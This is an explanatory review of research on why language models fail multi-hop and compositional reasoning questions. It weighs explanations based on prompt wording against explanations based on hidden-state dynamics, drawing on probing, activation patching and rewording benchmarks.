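# Whether reasoning errors in language models can be explained by what happens inside the model

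## The question, and how a model combines facts without writing the steps

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A compositional question requires combining two or more separate facts or operations. Language models get many of these questions wrong, sometimes even when they answer every part correctly on its own. Researchers have looked for the cause in the wording of the question and in the numbers the network computes between reading the question and giving the answer.

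A language model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but then complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with someone else's name. The combined prompt is a two-hop question, a compositional question that chains two facts. John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use this prompt as their running example in *Hopping Too Late*. They collected between 202 and 595 such failures for each of six openly available models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of the network), after checking that the model got both halves right in isolation. A model's compositionality gap is the share of compositional questions it fails although it answers each part correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the term to 2023 work by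 Ofir Press and colleagues.

In this literature, saying that the model "knows" both facts means only that it produces them when asked for them directly. A model may reliably produce a fact after one prompt but fail to produce it in the middle of another, and much of the research on these errors tries to find out why.

Newer training runs have not removed the problem. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model scored between 99.1 and 100 percent when the prompt asked directly for a named person's birth year. When the year depended on an intermediate person whom the prompt did not ask about, most models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These research models are much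 smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the percentages do not apply to those systems. But the results show that a model can recall single facts almost perfectly and still be almost unable to combine them.

### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these lists one layer at a time; the models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 layers. The list that stands for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state and leaves the earlier contents in the sum, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

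new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The two added terms come from the layer's two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes how much weight to give to that position and every earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, feed-forward sublayers often transform information and retrieve stored facts, while attention mainly routes and combines information. This division is approximate, but it is enough to follow most of the experiments on two-hop questions.

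After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and then the computation runs again for the next token.

Attention runs only backwards, so in the Imagine prompt the hidden state above "Imagine" can draw on "The spouse of the performer of" but not on "is". The answer comes from the hidden state above "is", the last token. Whatever the network computes about John Lennon at the earlier position therefore has to reach the last one, unless the network computes it again there.

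The other feature is that layers run in a fixed order, once per token. Suppose that a representation of John Lennon first forms in layer 20 of a 32-layer model. Only the twelve layers above can use it. In the one-hop prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", by contrast, the name is in the input, so every layer can use it. If the feed-forward sublayers that supply Lennon's marriage are in the lower layers, the model can retrieve the fact for the one-hop prompt, but in the two-hop prompt the representation of Lennon forms after those layers have run. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation for the two-hop failures they observed. In the successful cases, they saw early layers form the bridge entity at the position of "Imagine", middle layers pass information to the last token, and later layers produce the target.

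A later paper, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined questions with up to four hops in two models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. With more hops, the final answer often became readable in the hidden states at an earlier layer than the bridge entities it supposedly depended on. The reversal did not appear in two-hop questions, so the step-by-step sequence is still a common pattern for prompts like the *Imagine* example, but not a general rule. The paper therefore explains errors differently, attributing them either to early layers that retrieve too little of what the later hops need or to attention in the deeper layers that does not pick out the answer strongly enough from what the network has retrieved.

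Latent reasoning is combining facts inside the network in this way, without writing down the intermediate steps. The alternative is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning steps before its answer. Writing out a step gets around the shortage of layers. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of the text, and the network processes it from the lowest layer upwards on its next pass.

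Latent reasoning still matters when a model writes out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* treats latent and written reasoning as independent. If two models write the same number of steps, but one chains two facts in each step and the other uses only one, the first could in principle get twice as far. Meanwhile, systems that write long chains of thought have become very capable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and says that how to interpret what such systems are doing is scientifically far from settled.

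### Wording and internal states are not simple rivals

One possible explanation of the Imagine error is that surface features of the prompt caused it. These are properties of the text, such as word choice, order, length or format, that can change while the problem stays the same. On this view, the model responds to patterns in the text, and some phrasings trigger the wrong one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports cases of this kind from everyday causal problems. Changing a single word so that a different outcome became correct produced similar failures in people and models, and even seemingly idiosyncratic mistakes recurred across different models. These were not pure surface changes, because changing the correct answer changes the problem. The paper also compared prompts that differ only in framing, which is a pure surface change.

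Shortcuts, learned associations that lead to an answer without the required intermediate step, support the surface account. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in the training text, a model can get the two-hop question right without retrieving Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) therefore argued that tests of latent reasoning should exclude such cases. Biran and colleagues did so by dropping every question that a model could still answer when they shortened it to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

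When a model mostly succeeds through shortcuts based on association, a wrong answer may mean only that the association was missing and that there was no chain of hops to break. Real models probably use both association and hops. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) expected a single prediction to draw on several routes at once, from matching words that occur together to actual hops.

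The other candidate is representation dynamics, the way hidden states change from layer to layer and from token to token. An error might occur, for example, because the bridge entity formed too late, or because it formed but then had no influence. The explanation need not concern particular entities. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured only how much hidden states change between neighbouring tokens and between neighbouring layers. In a model trained for reasoning, both changes tended to be larger in responses that reached correct answers than in those that reached incorrect ones, most clearly near the end of the generated text. The difference was small in a comparison model without that training. These results are correlational, so the dynamics may have caused the errors, or harder questions may have produced both the smaller changes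 and the errors.

It is tempting to set these two explanations against each other and ask which one the data favour. The structure of a transformer makes that contest empty unless somebody states it with more care. Write X for the prompt, H for the full set of hidden states at every layer and token, and Y for the answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out as a formal proposition that the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions only through the running sum of hidden states. The prompt enters at the bottom, everything after that reads hidden states, and the probabilities of the next token come from the last of them. Once H is fixed, the prompt has nothing left to add:

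P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | H)

Someone who has all of a model's hidden states cannot predict its answer any better by also looking at the prompt. (If the answer has several tokens, each new token joins the prompt and the same argument applies.) This is true for every question, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. It would also be true of a transformer that only looked up pairs of words that often occur together. So it cannot be evidence that reasoning errors have an interesting internal explanation.

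The equation P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X) is also true, because with the network's weights fixed, the prompt determines every hidden state that the network computes from it. The first equation therefore supports explaining Y by hidden states no more than this one supports explaining it by the prompt's wording.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a paper on reading information out of hidden states, points out that a hidden state is a function of the prompt, so it cannot contain more information about anything, in the information-theoretic sense, than the prompt does. The network's computation can make that information easier to extract. The paper compares this to encryption. An encrypted document and its plain version carry the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version.

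A similar point comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect through intermediate variables, or mediators. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the method to language models to trace how gender bias passes from input to output through internal components. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) observe that every component of a network counts as a mediator between input and output, so the challenge is to find a few that matter and that a person can interpret. They think whole layers explain little because each layer carries so many things at once.

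The claim to test is that a small, interpretable part of H, called Z, accounts for errors across many wordings. For the Imagine prompt, Z might be whether the hidden state above "Imagine" represents John Lennon by the middle layers. If a model fails on the original wording but succeeds on "The performer of Imagine was married to", the wording made the difference. If Z was absent in the first case and present in the second, the internal account is also right, because the wording changed Z and Z changed the answer.

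To be useful, the internal explanation must generalize, which means Z must also separate failures from successes for the next twenty phrasings and the next hundred songs. If each phrasing fails through a different internal process, a list of the phrasings that cause errors is the better explanation, even though every failure also involved hidden states.

A small part of H can be stable across wordings. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a single internal feature that became active on school mathematics problems under several differently worded instructions, including "Explain how" and "Solve carefully". A prompt that only imitated the format of step-by-step reasoning activated it less than a plain question did. The feature is as general as an explanation of errors needs to be, but the same analysis suggests that it signals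 a mode of working and does not directly predict whether the answer will be right.

### Predict, locate, change

How much we can learn from a finding about the cause of errors depends on which of three standards it meets. The weakest is prediction, which requires an internal signal to predict errors better than the text of the question does. The comparison with the text is essential because long or obscure questions are harder, and a probe (a small classifier that learns to predict something from hidden states) can score well just by detecting difficulty that a reader could also see in the question.

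Conditional probing gives this standard an exact form. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state, and subtract the performance of the former from that of the latter. In their notation the hidden state φ(X) contributes

I(φ(X) → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ(X))

where H(Y | ·) now stands for the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best predictor of a chosen type, for instance a linear one, and Y is whatever the probe predicts, here whether the answer is wrong. If the hidden state adds nothing that such a predictor can use, the difference is zero. The result depends heavily on B. A count of the words in the question is easy to beat, and a strong language model that reads the question and estimates its difficulty is not. Studies of error prediction can meet this standard when they include a good question-only baseline,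 meaning a predictor that uses only what is known about the question. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem is stricter still, because then the question is identical and its text cannot explain the difference.

A signal can predict errors very well without showing what went wrong. To meet the next standard, it must locate the step that failed. In the Imagine case, the network may never have retrieved Lennon, may have retrieved him too late, or may have retrieved him in time but not used him. Asking the model each half of the question separately can rule out a missing fact, but it can't distinguish between these three failures. Researchers can look for the bridge entity, Lennon, with readout methods, which translate a hidden state into words or predicted tokens.

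In 2024, Yang and colleagues measured each hop separately in LLaMA 2 models. Mentioning the bridge entity indirectly strengthened its internal trace in about 70 percent of cases. In about 60 percent of cases, strengthening that trace made the model's output more consistent with what it produced when asked about the entity directly. Both happened in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. On average, the evidence was much stronger for the first hop than for the complete route. However, the work of Liu and colleagues suggests that entities may become readable in a different order from the one in which the network uses them.

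Experiments that train a model from scratch can locate a failure with more certainty, because the experimenter decides which facts the model sees and in which combinations. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built an artificial body of text of this kind and tracked a purpose-built transformer through training. Its accuracy on two-hop questions with new bridge entities rose and then declined. They traced the decline to the second hop, at a stage when the model could still recall both facts. The experiment does not show whether the large models that people use fail at the same step.

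Locating a failure with a readout still leaves a gap, since information can be present in a hidden state without the network using it. Barez and colleagues make this point about readouts and probes in general. The strongest standard closes the gap by intervention: changing the signal, with the prompt held fixed, changes the answer in the predicted way. Mueller and colleagues express the effect of such a change as

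IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z is the internal part under study, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Yoko Ono". The first term comes from the ordinary run, where the network sets z to z₁. In the second term, the experimenter overwrites z with z₂ and lets the rest of the computation continue. The "do" marks that the value came from outside. Experimenters usually do this by activation patching, where z₂ is a hidden state from another layer or another run.

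The answer must change "in the predicted way" because almost any sufficiently rough interference with a network changes its answer. A convincing test would require predicting the new answer beforehand. One could record the hidden state above "Jolene" in "The spouse of the performer of Jolene is" and place it above "Imagine" in the original prompt. If that state carries the bridge entity, Dolly Parton, and later layers use it, the model should now answer with her husband, Carl Dean. The same test can be run in reverse to repair an error. Restoring the missing bridge entity should bring back "Yoko Ono" without changing unrelated answers.

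An effect that appears for only one phrasing of a question would still not support the general claim. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called paraphrase consistency. If s is the effect of the intervention on one paraphrase of a question, the question's score is 1 − Var(s)/E(s²), calculated over its paraphrases, and these scores are then averaged over questions. The score is 1 when the intervention has the same effect on every paraphrase, and 0 when the effects on different paraphrases cancel out. This comes close to measuring whether a small part of H plays the same role across many phrasings.

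Failed interventions are harder to interpret because networks often have several routes to the same output, so removing one changes little. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified set of components typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance.

Rewording experiments cannot meet the interventional standard by themselves. Changing a prompt's wording can change every hidden state downstream, so the experiment cannot identify which internal change mattered. It can show that wording has an effect and supply the range of phrasings on which an internal explanation must be tested. The same limit applies to most outside research on commercial models, because developers usually release the text a model writes but not its hidden states.

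Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the next. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of models solving mathematics problems step by step. After only the first written step, the probe separated attempts that would fail from those that would succeed with an AUROC of 0.79. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance.) A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same step reached 0.59. Because this classifier was so simple and did not use the question, the comparison is weaker than the predictive standard strictly requires. More relevant evidence is that the probe's scores also tended to differ between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, though only 13 to 24 problems per model had attempts of both kinds.

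Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to prevent the errors, and none meaningfully improved accuracy. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The failures are better evidence that it is diagnostic than that it is not causal. In the most direct test, blending hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero, so the intervention evidently damaged much more than the error signal. A more precise change might have worked. The experiment does show that a probe can give early warning of an error without providing a way to correct it.

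## Experiments that reword the question

In a rewording experiment, researchers give a model the same problem in two wordings. If the model answers one version correctly and the other wrongly, it evidently has the facts and can carry out the steps, so the wording made the difference, not missing knowledge. This is the best argument for blaming reasoning errors on surface features. The evidence is experimental, while much of the research on hidden states is correlational, and the method works on any model that accepts text.

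*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists the usual kinds of change, among them paraphrases, misspellings, new layouts and padding with inessential text. A stable model should give the same answer after any of these. Researchers usually report the change in accuracy. If T(q) is the reworded version of question q, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

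gap = average over all questions of [correct(q) − correct(T(q))]

The accuracy gap between the original and reworded questions equals the share of questions the model gets right only in the original wording minus the share it gets right only after rewording. The gap can therefore be small even when many answers change.

### From GSM-Symbolic to recent models

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step school mathematics problems, into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each question. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants, by up to 15 percent, and by up to 65 percent on a further set with added clauses that looked relevant but were not. *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

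That conclusion has not held up well for the basic variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the openly available models. Because fifty variants of one hard question are not fifty independent trials, the analysis used a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline difficulty. The change in accuracy was then statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the effect lost significance in half of the remaining cases. A non-significant drop may still be real, especially with only 100 underlying questions. However, changing the numbers also changes the right answer, so the test does not isolate the effect of wording.

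The same changes barely affect a more recent model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified GSM-Symbolic problems and let it write out its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 97.9 percent on the original problems to 96.6 percent on the modified ones. The model solved only the original problem in 18 pairs and only the modified one in 5. In the other 977 pairs, it solved both or neither.

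Other changes still lower accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful variant of each kind of change. "Padding" means stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or line breaks, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

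| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores only slightly, except in GPT-5, although the surface explanation depends most on paraphrasing being harmful. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. Typos lowered every model's score by several points, but some of these errors may be failures of reading, because a misspelt word reaches the network as different tokens and has to be identified before the network can reason about the question. Writing out a chain of thought helped only a little. With the most harmful word-level changes,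 it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Romanou and colleagues also separated the variation in correctness between questions from the variation between wordings of the same question. Wording accounted for about half of the total variation in most open models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because they ran each prompt only once and some answers might have changed even with the same wording.

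### Problems that look like other problems

The opposite design, which changes the problem but keeps the text nearly the same, gives the surface explanation more support. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 well-known riddles and edited a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the edited version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

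Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. They got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right and 50.7 percent of the edited ones. A hundred people got 50.5 percent of the real riddles right and 80.5 percent of the edited ones. In 90.8 percent of their failures on edited riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

Memory seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the edited version correctly were 0.76 times as high. A memorized riddle evidently works as a shortcut that leads to wrong answers once the problem changes. This is stronger support for the surface explanation than a drop in average accuracy, because resemblance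 to a known text helps predict which questions the model will get wrong and what kind of wrong answer it will give.

The results warrant caution because no model used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reconsider. Some of the edited riddles are also odd questions. The wording "How is this possible?" suggests a puzzle, so it is reasonable for a reader to look for one, although most people were not misled.

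The large difference between models is a more serious problem for a purely textual explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8 to 30.1 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8 to 91.1. Both were given the same 60 texts and could recite 43 percent of the original riddles almost word for word, so some other difference between the models must explain why Claude failed so much more often.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 46 models with 142 people on everyday causal problems. Some of the problems change one word in a way that alters the correct outcome, while others change a word that should make no difference. In one of the latter, something hot is on the table, a person turns on the stove, and the question is whether the hot thing gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder" 79 percent of the time when it was coffee, but less than 1 percent of the time when it was stew. One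 of the models, Gemma 4 12B, was even more sensitive to such words, and it tended to fail on the same ones as people (the correlation was 0.40).

The study then looked for the parts of the model behind this sensitivity. Each attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. The experimenters ran a problem, such as one with a painting north of a person, and replaced one head's output with its output from a slightly different prompt. The different prompt changed either the relation, for example from north to south, or only the content, for example from a painting to a mountain. The study classed a head as content-sensitive if replacing its output had a larger effect when only the content changed.

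Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded most to the relation did less harm than switching off heads at random. So the effect of an irrelevant word depends on identifiable parts of the network. However, removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy, so they help produce right answers as well as wrong ones. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 percent on the main set of problems, compared with 71 percent for people, and their answers were less like people's. The study did not examine these models' internals, so its results don't show whether they avoid these errors by relying less on content or by having better patterns.

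### One error with both explanations

A prompt affects the answer only through the model's hidden states, so every effect of wording must have some mechanism inside the model. It may not be possible to find that mechanism for a particular error. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) tried to find it for errors that appear when familiar words are removed from causal questions.

The CLadder test gives probabilities in a short story and asks a question about them. A typical story is about husbands who do or don't set an alarm. Yu replaced "husband" with X₂ and "alarm" with X₃ throughout, without changing the numbers, the question or the right answer. Yu did the same with CRASS, a multiple-choice test about what would have happened if events had gone differently. On 200 CRASS questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 84.5 to 50.5 percent, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.0 to 44.5 percent.

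Such a drop could occur because the placeholders remove information that the model needs, or because the information survives in the hidden states in a form that the rest of the network fails to use. Yu argues for the second explanation, which he calls representational misalignment.

His most direct evidence comes from activation patching on CLadder. He ran Qwen2.5-7B on the original wording, saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt about 80 percent of the way up the network, and copied it into the run with placeholders. Accuracy on the placeholder version rose from 53.5 to 60.5 percent, close to the 61.5 percent for the original wording. The patched answers matched the answers to the original wording on 97 percent of questions, compared with 68.5 percent when the copied state came from an unrelated question. When he copied the state from a question that the model had answered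 differently, the output moved towards that question's answer.

Both explanations are true for these errors. Changing the words caused them, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The new words had this effect through the hidden state at the last token, because replacing that state mostly undid the errors even with the placeholders still in the prompt. Someone trying to fix the errors could restore the familiar words or change how the network processes the placeholders.

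The evidence for misalignment in particular is weaker. At 80 percent of the way up the model's layers, the last hidden state may already contain the model's decision, and copying a decision from one run to another doesn't show where the second run went wrong. It also doesn't show that the placeholder run still had the information, because the copied state came from the other run. To show that, Yu relies on a probe that he trained on the original wordings to recognize which of 12 groups of variable names a story used. The probe was right 48 percent of the time on the placeholder versions, so the hidden states retain something about the story, but recognizing that a story is about alarms takes far less information than answering the question.

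He also trained the model further on both wordings of CLadder questions. This raised the probe's accuracy to 69.5 percent and reduced the gap on CRASS from 34.0 to 24.8 points, although the training included no CRASS questions. The training therefore repaired at least part of the loss. The rest may be a real loss of information, because CRASS depends on everyday knowledge and a placeholder can hide a word that the reader needs. The patching experiment avoids this problem because CLadder supplies the numbers, but the gap there was only 8 points, and on larger samples it was not clearly different from zero.

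If placeholders shifted every hidden state in the same direction, a single correction would work for every question. Yu estimated such corrections from 500 pairs of prompts, first using the average difference and then more flexible functions. None closed the gap on the causal tests, and one widened it from 8.0 to 13.5 points. On a test of logical deduction, however, a flexible correction reduced the gap from 9 points to 1. For the causal questions, the hidden state explains each error individually, but nobody has yet found a short description of what goes wrong in all of them.

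### Why most rewordings do no harm

Any change in the prompt changes hidden states, but most paraphrases don't change the answer, so the difference must shrink or stop affecting the output somewhere in the network. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tracked this difference through the layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differed in the characters' names or in number formats, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". At each layer, they measured how far the two versions had diverged using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

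When rewording a question turned a right answer wrong, the model's internal states for the two versions drifted further apart through the layers, whereas they stayed close when the answer survived. In Mistral 7B, the difference was about 1.7 times as large in the failed pairs as in the stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some difference at the last layer is expected, because different answers require different outputs. The early difference is more informative, but it is of limited use for telling failed pairs from stable ones. Even an index of how steadily the difference grows across the layers, including the last ones, separated the two groups with an AUROC of at most 0.679.

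Han and colleagues also tried to reverse 60 failures in each model by copying in hidden states from the successful run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed. This worked for 43 failures in Llama 3 8B, 3 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They infer that the damage passes through a narrow route in Llama and spreads widely in the other two. But Yu's patch did work in Qwen2.5-7B, on another task and at the last token. Han and colleagues' patches may have failed there only because the important difference had already moved to a position they didn't patch.

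The answer went from right to wrong in between 28.8 and 45.1 percent of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the small drops that Długosz and colleagues found in most open models. The count leaves out answers that went from wrong to right, so it doesn't distinguish harmful wording from general instability.

Attention may help explain why irrelevant content leads to errors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, answered arithmetic problems containing superficially related but useless information, it gave far more attention to that information in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This fits the idea that distractors cause errors when the model fails to filter them out. It is only a correlation, though, and the model may attend to more of the prompt because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

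When the change is more drastic than a paraphrase, some models can partly work out the new meanings from context. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. The disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the names of all actions and relations with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 38 percent of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones, and GPT-4.1 fell from 92 to 18 percent. QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long chains of thought, fell from 96 to 35 percent, keeping more than a third of its accuracy on puzzles where most models without this training failed.

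The choice of words mattered enormously. Over 15 vocabularies for the same puzzles, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent. It did worst when the new words had a logic of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they had little to do with each other. (One vocabulary consisted of random strings, and there the model recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it back, probably because its training text had included something similar.)

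As QwQ-32B wrote, its hidden states for "attack", which meant "pick up" in one vocabulary, became more like its hidden states for the words with that meaning in other vocabularies. Most of this change happened in the first 7,000 tokens. To test whether the change helped, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged these later states over vocabularies and mixed them into an early stage of new attempts. Accuracy rose, by up to ten points for some vocabularies. From the middle layers upwards, the averaged states helped more than random ones. In the early layers even random states helped, perhaps because they weakened the ordinary meaning of "attack".

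The adaptation doesn't seem to require reasoning training. When the experimenters ran QwQ-32B's base model (the version from before that training) over the same text, its hidden states shifted in much the same way, but a little more slowly. However, the base model doesn't by itself write the thousands of tokens over which the shift takes place. QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per attempt on the disguised puzzles, compared with 3,600 on the ordinary ones. Whether an unfamiliar wording leads to an error may therefore depend partly on how much the model writes before it answers.

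## Experiments that test the parts and the whole separately

A model that fails a two-hop question may not know one of the facts, and rewording the question can't rule this out if the model fails every version. The usual control is to ask for each fact on its own, keep only the questions whose parts the model answers correctly, and then ask the combined question.

### Measuring the compositionality gap

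Suppose that a model gets both parts right for 50 out of 100 two-hop questions. Of those 50, it answers 30 correctly and 20 wrongly when the parts are combined. Then

compositionality gap = (all parts right, whole wrong) / (all parts right) = 20/50 = 40 percent

Papers use different denominators, which makes their figures hard to compare. The same 20 failures are 20 percent of all 100 questions, but 31 percent of the model's 65 wrong answers if it also gets 45 of the other 50 questions wrong.

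In a paper first released in 2022, Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percent in GPT-3 models, and it did not shrink as the models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found some improvement since then. They used four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author and the Spanish word for an antonym. The gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, but it did not fall between the models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers.

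A model's average gap is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of question, because the gap varies widely between tasks. On a wider set of 18 tasks, the gap of a small Llama 3 model ranged from 20 to 100 percent. How often the model got the parts right on a task was not correlated with how often it got the combination right (r² = 0.00).

### Correct answers that skip a step

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. If 10 of the 30 correct answers in the example came from shortcuts, dropping those questions leaves 20 failures out of 40, and the gap rises to 50 percent.

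The common filter for shortcuts hides part of the question and checks whether the model still gives the right answer, as Biran and colleagues did with "The spouse of Imagine is". *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this test to sort questions into two groups. The shortcut group held questions that a model could answer with the subject or one of the relations masked. The latent-reasoning group held questions that the model could not answer this way, that had only one correct answer, and for which the model named the right bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning. For LLaMA 2 7B, 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions went into the shortcut group and 328 into the latent-reasoning group. In all eight models, the shortcut group was between 3.7 and 6.7 times as large as the latent-reasoning group, and many questions fitted neither.

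The filter can be wrong in both directions. A model may guess "Spanish" from a shortened question about a country's language because few answers are likely, and still use both facts when it sees the whole question. A model that names the bridge entity in writing may also not have used it when answering directly. Invented facts avoid the problem because no training text links them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two such facts, and *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found much the same for people who did not appear in the combined questions used for training.

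Another approach is to put the facts in the prompt. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two documents, each containing one of the required facts. For example, the models had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position, chief of protocol. They dropped every question that the models could answer with a document missing, then translated the rest so that the question and documents could be in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese.

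Changing the language of the second document, which contains the answer, lowered scores by an average of 8.5 points across the models. Changing the language of the first lowered them by less than one point. But failures to combine the facts did not generally make up a larger share of the errors when languages were mixed. Of the questions Gemma 3 27B answered incorrectly, it got both sub-questions right in 18 percent when everything was in Chinese and in 8 percent when the documents were in other languages. Across all the languages, the figure was between 3 and 18 percent with one language and between 5 and 11 percent with several. In most cases where the model's final answer was wrong, it had also gotten at least one sub-question wrong.

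The opposite pattern was common too. For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, Gemma failed the first sub-question but not the second in 33 percent of the cases where it got the whole question right. The filter had already removed questions that the model could answer without the first document, which is evidence against a shortcut. Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the right answer by deleting its words, and the first document accounted for at least a third of the effect. Adding documents on similar topics sharply reduced accuracy in these cases. The model evidently used information from the first document that it could not produce when asked for it directly. Failing a part in isolation therefore doesn't prove that the information is unavailable, and a test that keeps only questions with correct parts leaves such cases out.

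Meng and colleagues also tried to repair the cases where the model answered both sub-questions correctly but got the original question wrong. They gave the model the sub-questions one at a time, then showed it its answers and asked the original question again. The average score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, rose from 7.2 to 39.8 percent. Copying the answer to the second sub-question should have been enough, since it is also the answer to the original question. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the score, which penalizes different wording, and not from a failure to combine facts.

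### Checking that the model knows the facts reliably

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Suppose a model produces each fact for 90 percent of phrasings and always combines facts correctly. It would still fail 19 percent of questions that need two facts (1 − 0.9²) and 57 percent of those that need eight (1 − 0.9⁸). These failures would look like a compositionality gap that grows with the length of the problem.

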